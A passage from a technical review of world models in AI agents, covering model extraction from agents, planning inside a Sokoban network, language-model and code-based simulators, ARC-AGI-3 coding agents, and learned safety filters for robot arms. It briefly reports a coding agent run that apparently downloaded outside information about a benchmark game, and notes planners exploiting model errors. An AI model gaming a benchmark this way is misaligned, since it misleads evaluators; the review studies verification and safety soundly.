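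However, an appendix states that the agents were model-based: each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to calculate its choices. The procedure used only those choices, but it was recovering a model that the experimenters had built in. Most of the remaining error probably came from that model. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 would be off by about 0.03 on average. This is almost exactly the error at depth 600. The experiment therefore shows that the queries work, but not that a model-free agent would have an accurate model to recover.

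### How much the assumptions do

Richens and colleagues hope that testers could extract models of environments too complex for people to model themselves, then use those models to check an agent's plans. The tester would first need some reason to believe that the agent is competent. Actually running the bets would provide one, but then the tester could learn the same thing by counting how often the robot reached square 3. The procedure is useful only if evidence of competence comes from other tasks and carries over to these unusual bets.

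The tester also has to name the states, and the agent must be able to interpret a name like "square 3" to pursue a goal about it. The procedure does not discover states that the tester has left out, so if the tester omits the vase in the corridor, the recovered table won't include it.

The vase raises another difficulty because breaking it is irreversible. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, and the bets require the agent to repeat the same transition many times. Many of the outcomes that matter most for safety are also irreversible, so the proof does not cover them.

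*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects to the assumption of uniform competence. General agents are better at some goals than others, so a single failure rate for all goals doesn't show which transitions an agent models accurately. For each transition, the paper considers the goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. High performance on those goals, even at a small depth, would support a claim about that transition alone. The bets on the slippery floor already have this property. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only $n$ goals of this type, so the objection applies more to how they state the theorem than to the proof.

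### Simpler bets, random choices and hidden states

The bets are also more complicated than they look, because the goal with ten trials, written out in full, lists all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. Richens and colleagues used similar pairs in their experiments. For example, a perfect robot on the slippery floor would prefer three successes in a row (probability 0.34) to one failure (0.30), but would prefer one failure to four successes in a row (0.24). These two choices place the probability of success on a single trial between 0.68 and 0.72.

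Cifuentes also allows the agent to choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that picks its bet by flipping a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, whatever the floor is like, so its choices would reveal nothing about the floor.

Cifuentes proves that the result still holds under partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can place its bet and then act at random, because without a deadline it will eventually complete the trials by chance. It may never find out whether it won, but it only needs to choose the bet that is more likely to succeed.

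This makes the theorem look more like a result about answering questions than about skilful behaviour. The goals refer to the true states, so choosing well between them requires knowing the true probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the result fails for goals about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

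### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt had already proved a related theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), about agents that have to keep performing well when their environment changes rather than when their goal does. An agent that can adapt to a large enough set of these changes must have learned a causal model of how the data arise.

This requires more knowledge than reaching many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose a state records whether a pump is running and whether an alarm is on. To plan, an agent only needs the probability of each combination after each action, not whether a failed pump sets off the alarm or the alarm shuts off the pump. But if an engineer disconnects the alarm, the effect on the pump depends on which is true, and the transition table recovered from the bets would not generally show which.

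### Containing a model and computing with one

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a robot could store a list with the entry L for every $k$ up to 6 and R from 7 onwards. The list encodes the probability 0.7, but the robot never calculates with that number. The published version's title, *General agents need world models* (2025), suggests a stronger claim.

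If a tester assumes that an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same queries recover that model, including its mistakes. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. Whether it does is the third verification question, and evidence on that has to come from inside the network.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of this kind for a model-free agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. A box can get permanently stuck, so acting without looking ahead is risky. Stuck boxes also make some states unreachable from others, so the theorem doesn't apply.

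*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network trained on 250 million moves of Sokoban. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates all three layers three times before each move. Earlier work found that such agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban and do better with extra time to compute, although they have no dynamics model to search.

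Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these numbers, one square at a time. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, if at all. Another predicted the direction of the agent's own next step onto the square, if any. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

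The routes also changed in ways that resemble a search. The network extended them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. In some levels it first formed a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the plans decoded from it predicted its later actions better.

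To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each type. The controls used random directions of similar size.

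| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely from one random direction to another, but the edits to the third layer leave little doubt that the encoded routes influence the agent's moves. They don't show that one edit is enough to set a new plan, because Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every step. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples.

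However, a plan records only what the agent will do, while a world model must also represent what would follow from other actions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, come closer to finding a world model by partly reverse-engineering a similar Sokoban network. They found weights that encode how each action changes a position, which the network uses to extend its plans from square to square. When a planned route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

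Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights part of a learned transition model. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every square, and a checker who understands them at one square knows what they compute everywhere. Othello-GPT has separate rules for separate lines, so understanding one rule doesn't tell a checker what the others do. But part of the convolutional network's regularity comes from its architecture, which already matches the grid. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and early signs of it in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

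## Language models used as simulators and as writers of simulators

Taufeeque and colleagues needed careful reverse engineering to find the transition rules in a Sokoban network. Language models allow two more direct approaches. A developer can have a language model predict the result of each action and pass the predictions to a planner, or have it write a program that computes the results. Both approaches give an explicit world model, but a person can check much more of a program than of a language model's predictions.

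### Planning with a language model's predictions

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, gave one language model two jobs. With one prompt, $c$, it suggests actions, and with another, $c'$, it predicts what an action would do:

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid s_t, c) \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(s \mid s_t, a_t, c')$$

The states are descriptions in ordinary words. Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero also uses, explores sequences of actions and returns to the ones whose predicted states score well. Hao and colleagues call this reasoning via planning (RAP).

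They tested it on Blocksworld, where a plan must rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. The language model predicts which facts a move changes, and a program updates the description. The search favours moves that the language model rates as likely and states that meet more of the goal's conditions. The table gives the share of problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves required. In the chain-of-thought rows, the language model writes a plan step by step without tracking states.

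| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 search iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Extra attempts don't explain the improvement, because LLaMA-33B still solved only 23%, 7% and 0% when it wrote ten plans per problem and any correct one counted. But RAP also chose from a list of moves that were valid in the predicted state, while chain of thought could produce illegal moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the language model's predictions.

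RAP's search uses the predictions, but the language model's preference for certain moves also affects it, so a good plan may result as much from that preference as from the predictions. In mathematics problems, where each action is a sub-question, RAP also rewards answers that the language model gives consistently across several samples, even if they are wrong.

Later agents also use language models to predict the results of actions. According to the survey *World Models*, WebDreamer has a language model predict the pages that clicks and typing would lead to, and it outperforms agents that don't look ahead. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), the language model also receives a written list of the rules the agent has worked out so far. People can read the list, but the language model still has to apply the rules and may make mistakes.

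### Training a language model to predict the next state

RAP used its language model without further training. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much better a language model simulates an environment after being trained to do so. They recorded GPT-4o's successful and failed attempts at tasks in four text environments. For a fifth, StableToolBench, they used a public dataset of single calls to software tools. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response and whether the task was complete, given the history and the latest action.

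| Environment | Task | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | Simple science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | Finding and buying a product | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | Responses of software tools | 0.0% | 48.9% | – |

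The percentages count only responses that exactly match the real one, so harmless differences in wording count as errors. The best prompted models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with three examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also receives the full starting state, which the agent doesn't see, so it can look up what is inside a closed cabinet when the agent opens it. Its success in ALFWorld rooms with new layouts is also less surprising because the prompt describes the layout.

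The consistency ratio tests longer runs. An agent performs a whole task inside the trained simulator, and Li and colleagues then replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The table gives the average for seven agents.

Even when the average is high, some action sequences that succeed in the simulator fail in the real environment. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every game inside the simulator, but only 69% of those action sequences worked in the real game, where the same agent normally succeeds 97% of the time. WebShop has a more basic problem, because a simulator can't predict everything the shop sells. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

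Even so, the WebShop simulator helped agents decide whether to buy a product, which ends the episode and can't be undone. Agents simulated the purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, GPT-4o's from 29% to 32% and GPT-5's from 51% to 53%. With 200 test games, a gain of two or three points for one agent could easily be due to chance, but all seven agents improved at every number of checks that Li and colleagues tried. In other experiments, agents trained on 1,000 simulated successes did about as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones. Agents that first learned to predict the environment also did better after reinforcement learning.

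The simulators work best for agents that behave like GPT-4o, whose runs they learned from. GPT-4o-mini more often takes actions that don't serve the task, and its consistency ratio was only 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. To see whether more varied data would help, Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second, and they conclude that diverse behaviour in the training data is crucial.

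Their full results support this less clearly. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds in SciWorld, so the higher ratio reflects a rise in successful replays from 6% to 10%. For the four agents that supplied no training data, the average success rate on replay barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Their success rate inside the simulator rose from 26% to 43%, compared with 37% in the real environment. The varied data thus turned a pessimistic simulator into an optimistic one, and a planner is more likely to exploit optimistic errors. The four agents that supplied the varied data were all trying to complete the task, so the data contained nothing like the random walks that made the taxi models much more robust.

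### A program that fits the records

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write the world model as a Python program. A state is a set of objects with named fields. A door, for example, has a position and two true-or-false fields, one for open and one for locked. The agent builds the program in a loop:

1. The agent acts, at random to begin with, and records each state, action and result.
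2. The language model receives a sample of the records and writes a transition function $\hat T$.
3. WorldCoder runs the function on all the records, $D$, and checks that $\hat T(s,a) = s'$ for every $(s,a,s')$ in $D$.
4. If some records don't fit, the language model receives them with the faulty program and repairs it.
5. The agent plans with the program and acts. If a new record contradicts the program, the repairs start again.

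Suppose an agent has tried three times to open a red door. The first draft of the program assumes that doors always open, and the record of a locked door staying shut contradicts it. The language model then writes a second draft:

```python
def use(door, carried):
    if door.locked and carried is None:
        return door
    return Door(door.colour, locked=False, open=True)
```

| Door | Agent carries | Real result | First draft | Second draft |
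|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, unlocked | Nothing | Opens | Right | Right |
| Locked | Nothing | Stays locked | Wrong | Right |
| Locked | Red key | Opens | Right | Right |
| Locked | Blue key (not yet tried) | Stays locked | Wrong | Wrong |

The second draft fits all three records, but it is wrong because a key only opens doors of its own colour. Rerunning it on the same records will never reveal the mistake. A program that only stored the three records would also fit them.

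Repairs often fail, so WorldCoder must also choose which draft to repair. For each draft, it keeps a beta distribution over the chance that one more repair will make the draft fit every record. If the draft fits a share $h$ of the records, this starts as $\mathrm{Beta}(1+5h,\; 1+5(1-h))$, and each failed repair adds 1 to the second parameter. A draft that fits 60% of the records starts with an average of 4/7, or 0.57, and one that fits 50% starts with 0.50. After two failed repairs, the better draft's average falls to 4/9, or 0.44, and WorldCoder becomes more likely to try the other one.

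WorldCoder also requires a program in which the agent can reach its goal. If the agent has only a blue key and has to open the red door, the faulty second draft meets this requirement, while the correct rule leaves no way through. The agent therefore tries the blue key, fails and records the result, which leads to a correction. Tang and colleagues found that without this requirement, and without knowledge carried over from earlier tasks, the agent couldn't solve their harder grid worlds. But the requirement favours the errors that a planner would exploit, which makes exploration efficient in a game but dangerous where a failed attempt does lasting damage.

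In Sokoban, WorldCoder learned a working program from its first 50 actions, using about $15 worth of language-model calls. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 had probably read descriptions of Sokoban, but knowing about the game wasn't enough to play it. ReAct, an agent that asks the language model for every move, solved only 15% of basic levels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once WorldCoder has a program, it can plan without further calls to the language model.

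### Randomness and hidden states

WorldCoder assumes that the agent sees the full state, already divided into objects, and that the same action always has the same effect. Its successors relax some of these assumptions and vary the search for programs. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search to write and debug the code. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a 2025 system turns game rules written in ordinary language into a Python simulator. OneLife learns rules with probabilistic effects.

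*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with hidden states. A description might mention a closed drawer but not its contents, so the program maintains a belief about what it can't see. It predicts how an action changes this belief, then corrects the belief when the next text arrives. As in WorldCoder, the language model repairs the program using its failed predictions. But PatchWorld accepts a repair only if it reduces the errors on a separate set of recorded episodes, because a program can reproduce its original records perfectly and still fail on new ones.

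They also trained a simulator using the method from *From Word to World*, with a language model of 4 billion parameters, and tested both on the same seven environments. The trained simulator predicted the next text much better, with a word-overlap score of 0.85 compared with 0.57 for the simpler version of PatchWorld. But agents that used the trained simulator to compare actions completed 63.5% of tasks, while agents that used the program completed 76.4%. One likely reason is that much of the text stays the same whichever action the agent takes, and predicting that part correctly doesn't help the agent choose.

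Looking ahead helped only slightly, however. An agent with no world model completed 74.4% of tasks, and the program's two-point lead came entirely from one environment, a maze. All the maze scores are multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were very few test episodes. In ALFWorld, the success rate was 17.5% without a world model and 6% with the program.

### Predicting what a program will do

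Meta's Code World Model (2025) has a similar name but a different purpose. According to the unrelated paper *Code World Model* (2026), Meta trained a language model on records of Python programs running, so that it learned to simulate their execution. The network is the world model, and the running program is the environment it simulates. The 2026 paper uses the name for another design, in which a coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in code and a video model turns it into images.

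*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that Meta's 32-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. This score measures how well the model repairs software, which may or may not depend on its predictions of what code will do. A checker can test those predictions separately by running a program and comparing each step with what the model predicted.

### Sampling a simulator and reading a program

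To find out what a prompted simulator predicts about locked doors, a checker has to query it about many of them. The prediction may change if the checker repeats the query, rewords it or includes a longer history. Even if the simulator made no mistakes in 1,000 random trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and higher for situations unlike those in the trials.

A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input, and a checker can read its code. Anyone who reads the second draft can notice that it never compares the key's colour with the door's, even without having seen a blue key fail. The code also allows a short proof that an agent with empty hands can never open a locked door in this model, because the function returns a locked door unchanged when the agent carries nothing.

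No method can settle such questions for every Python program, but a checker can try every input to a small one. A closed door can be any of six colours and either locked or unlocked, and the agent can carry one of six keys or nothing, which makes 6 × 2 × 7 = 84 cases. Larger programs need a proof that they meet a written specification, and such proofs are central to the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

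Like the proof about the robot and the staircase, these proofs hold only within the model. They also depend on how the program gets the information that the door is locked. WorldCoder receives this as a field in the game's state, but a robot would have to infer it from a camera image, perhaps with a neural network that is no easier to check than a prompted simulator.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well agents learn new environments. Its games are abstract and turn-based and come without instructions, so an agent has to discover what its actions do and how to win. An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how efficiently it completes them compared with first-time human players.

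*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that people can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, while frontier AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. In the study, a coding agent had to write a Python model of each game, check it against all earlier observations, simplify it and use it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. Rodionov discarded results from an earlier version of the setup, in which one run appears to have downloaded outside information about a game.

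A score alone doesn't show whether an agent formed a model of each game, or what kind. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent to find out how much the written program contributed. The first kept text notes on each game, and the second also had to maintain a program. The third was also prompted to simplify the program, and the fourth also had to check it against the recorded observations. All four could run Python at any time.

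At both levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did better with the text version than with the version that only had to maintain a program. The version with all the additions did best in every setting of the main study, sometimes by a small margin. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version also completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The public games are an easier demonstration set, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released after them, so it may have seen material about them in training.

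An agent that maintains a tested program and one that only takes notes can therefore both complete every level. The second agent might have relied on its notes, on short programs that it threw away, or on rules represented only in its activations. An agent can also complete a level without learning the right rules. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of play, in which some agents finished an early level without learning a rule that carried over to later ones. The theorem of Richens and colleagues can't be applied to these results, because it concerns agents that can reach many goals in one environment, and the benchmark tests only each game's own goal.

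An agent that writes an accurate program may still not act on it. The workspace in Rodionov's later study contained a tool that stops a plan as soon as the program mispredicts a frame. But the prompts never mentioned the tool, and the agent could send moves to the game without consulting the program.

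## Safety guarantees for robots that plan in a learned latent space

Rodionov's coding agent was free to ignore the program it had written. Engineers can prevent this in a robot by making it check every proposed action against a world model before carrying it out. Researchers have built filters that use such checks to override dangerous actions, and planners that leave a margin for the model's errors.

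### When failure can no longer be avoided

Suppose a robot arm grips an open bag of sweets by its closed end and pulls up sharply. Before any sweets fall, the arm reaches a point where nothing it does can prevent the spill, so a filter that intervenes only once the first sweet falls acts too late.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds these doomed states. An engineer first writes a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in every state that counts as a failure and positive elsewhere. The analysis then computes $V(s)$, the lowest value of $\ell$ that the robot will meet from state $s$ onwards if it always takes the safest action:

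$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state. If $V(s)$ is negative, no sequence of actions avoids failure. The safest action is the one whose next state has the highest $V$.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four squares, with a staircase on square 4. Square 3 slopes so steeply that the robot slides onto the stairs whatever command it gets. Let $\ell$ be −1 on square 4 and 1 everywhere else. Then $V(4) = -1$, and $V(3) = \min\{1, -1\} = -1$, although a robot on square 3 has not yet fallen. On square 2 the robot can still turn back, so $V(2) = 1$. The filter must therefore block the command R on square 2.

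### A filter inside a learned model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved this calculation into the latent space of a world model. Nobody can easily write a formula for spilled sweets, so they trained a classifier $\ell_\mu(z)$ on images that people or a simulator had labelled as safe or failed. The world model supplies the next latent state:

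$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p(\cdot \mid z,a)}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the futures that a random model may produce, which can hide a serious risk. With the values from the corridor, an action that leads to the stairs 40% of the time and to a safe square otherwise has an average value of 0.2, which counts as safe because it is positive. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a more cautious filter could use the worst of several sampled futures.

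If a state consists of three numbers, a program can divide each into 100 steps and compute $V$ for all million combinations. The latent state in one of their simulations has 544 numbers. Even with ten steps for each, the table would need $10^{544}$ entries, so they trained a neural network to approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. The training uses a discounted version of the formula:

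$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell_\mu(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, ensures the equation has a single solution, but also gives less weight to failures further ahead. If the slope in the corridor were longer, a robot $n$ steps from the stairs would have the value $1 - 2\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is positive for $n = 7$, so the filter would classify the robot as safe even though it was already sliding to its fall. The discount therefore has to be close to 1.

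When the robot is running, a base policy proposes an action and the world model predicts the next latent state. If $V$ of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action estimated to be safest. The base policy can be anything, including a person with a remote control.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with a three-number state, for which they could compute $V$ on a grid. Using images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. It prevented a crash from 240 of 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable, compared with 246 for a filter trained on the true state. When they removed right turns from the world model's training data, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

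In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The base policy toppled at least one of them in 36% of 50 runs, and the filter reduced this to 20%.

For the real robot, they trained a world model on 1,300 recordings of an arm handling a bag of Skittles, 150 of which showed deliberate spills. They also trained a bad base policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out.

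The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags much like the Skittles bags, but the dynamics model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

An exact $V$ would answer the second verification question, whether the behaviour is acceptable according to the model. But here both $V$ and the definition of failure are trained networks, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance. Only the experiments address whether the model matches the world. The third question, whether the behaviour comes from the model, is easier to answer because an engineer can log each override, although the base policy may not depend on the model at all.

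### From prediction errors to a safe tube

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) measure how wrong the model tends to be and plan with room for errors of that size. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no knowledge of how a network works.

Suppose a model predicts a robot's position in a corridor one step ahead. An engineer compares its predictions with 99 real steps that weren't used in training, and the largest error is 2 cm. If the next step comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so the chance that it exceeds 2 cm is at most 1%. Over a plan of ten steps, the chance that at least one error exceeds 2 cm is at most the sum of the chances for each step, or 10%.

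In general, let $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$ be the recorded errors in order of size. To keep the chance of any larger error over $T$ steps below $\delta$, the engineer uses the bound

$$q = r_{(k)}, \qquad k = \big\lceil (n+1)(1 - \delta/T) \big\rceil$$

With $n = 99$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $T = 10$, this gives $k = 99$, which selects the largest error. With only 50 recorded steps, $k$ would be 51, so there would be no finite bound.

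Nath and colleagues measure errors in the predicted latent state relative to their usual spread in each direction. If the vector $e$ is the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the camera image that followed, its score is $r = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$, where $\Sigma$ describes that spread. The bound $q$ on this score defines an ellipsoid that should contain the next error.

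Small errors accumulate over a plan. If the corridor robot followed its plan blindly, ten errors of 2 cm could put it 20 cm off course. If it corrected half of its deviation at every step, it could never be more than 4 cm off (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on). Nath and colleagues' planner therefore chooses a path and a rule for correcting deviations at the same time. All the states that errors within the bound could lead to form a tube around the path. At each step $k$, the planned latent state $\zeta_k$ has to satisfy

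$$g(\zeta_k) + \eta + \tau_k \le 0$$

The function $g$ is negative where a learned classifier detects no danger, $\tau_k$ allows for the width of the tube, and $\eta$ allows for mistakes by the classifier. The tube must also stay inside a region that contains 90% of the latent states in the calibration data, because the recorded errors are weak evidence about errors in unfamiliar states.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs, out of about 35 per task, that reached the goal without breaking the constraint.

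| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| Same planner without tubes | 97% | 28% | 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes clearly help with the cube and the rope. With the rope, the full method never touched the obstacle but sometimes missed the goal. Still, a system that was unsafe in 8% of runs would complete 35 safe runs in a row about once in twenty attempts. Nath and colleagues also ran a rope task on real robot arms, but only with the basic planner, so the safety method has no hardware results.

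The theorem behind the method guarantees less than these scores might suggest. It guarantees that the real latent states stay inside the tube with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. For the rope, the allowed failure probability was 40%, so the guaranteed probability is at most 60%. The guarantee also covers only a single plan of five or ten steps, while the robot makes a new plan at every step of a longer run. A separate calibration limits how often the classifier accepts a randomly chosen dangerous image, but the theorem doesn't combine this risk with the risk that the states leave the tube.

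Its main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that errors during operation come from the same conditions as the calibration errors. The calibration data are described as held out in the main text, but according to an appendix they came from the same expert runs that trained the models. If the same steps were used for both training and calibration, the calibration errors would tend to be too small. Planning also changes the conditions, because a planner may exploit the model's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did.

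Where the assumptions hold, this method answers more of the first verification question than the filter does, because $q$ bounds the mismatch between predictions and real observations. The tube addresses the second question, and the third is settled because the planner uses the model to choose every action. But $q$ bounds how far the prediction is from an encoding, not from the physical situation. It would be zero, the best possible value, for Zhu's useless encoder, which maps every history to the same constant.

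### Hazards that the camera does not show

An encoder can't preserve information the sensors never recorded. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe two ways this makes a safety filter fail and demonstrate both on a robot arm.

An estimation gap occurs when the observations don't reveal whether the robot is currently in danger. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera always lifted it.

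A prediction gap occurs when a robot can detect a failure once it happens but can't predict it. In one experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

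Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps that needs no trials with a filter. It measures the mutual information between the observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about whether the situation is safe, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing the observation. They estimate a lower bound on this quantity with a linear probe. For the wax, the ordinary camera removed 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared camera removed 80%. The probe's accuracy, 87% with the ordinary camera and 97% with the infrared, shows the difference less clearly, because most situations are safe and a probe can score well by usually answering "safe". For the rice, the ordinary camera removed 96%, since spilled rice is visible. This test therefore can't detect a prediction gap, which appears only when the model must predict several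 steps ahead.

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The robot still could not observe the temperature, so it lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary. They suggest that the model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk.

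For the rice, they used conformal prediction on 50 recorded spills to set each filter's threshold so that about 12% of spills would get through. The camera-only filter then had to stop any movement with a predicted failure probability above 2%, while the filter with touch had to stop only those above 24%. With either filter, the robot spilled in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours and the filter with touch allowed 60%.

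This guarantee limits how many dangerous movements the filter accepts, as long as future spills resemble the 50 recorded ones. It holds even if the model matches the world badly, but a poor model makes the filter reject useful actions.

### The price of a poor latent state

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how much of this excessive caution comes from the latent state itself. They sort recorded situations into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the dangerous actions in a cell only by refusing the safe ones too. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ dangerous ones, the overlap is the share of safe actions that have a dangerous neighbour:

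$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose three cells hold 50, 30 and 20 safe actions, and 0, 1 and 9 dangerous ones. A filter that accepts no recorded dangerous action has to refuse the last two cells entirely, so it loses half of the safe actions. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this type can do better than the overlap between safe and dangerous actions allows.

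The experiment compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. Only the camera images showed the block. For a 2% chance of accepting a hazard, each filter's threshold was the 11th lowest danger score among 598 hazards, since 2% of 599 (those hazards plus the new one being judged) is just under 12.

| Latent state that the filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
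|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the filter on the ordinary world model accepts 15% of the hazards that the block causes. Its encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. Mootz and colleagues tested the filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The 2% bound still held because most hazards involve the walls. A conformal guarantee limits the average acceptance rate across all hazards, so the rate for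 a rare type of hazard can be much higher.

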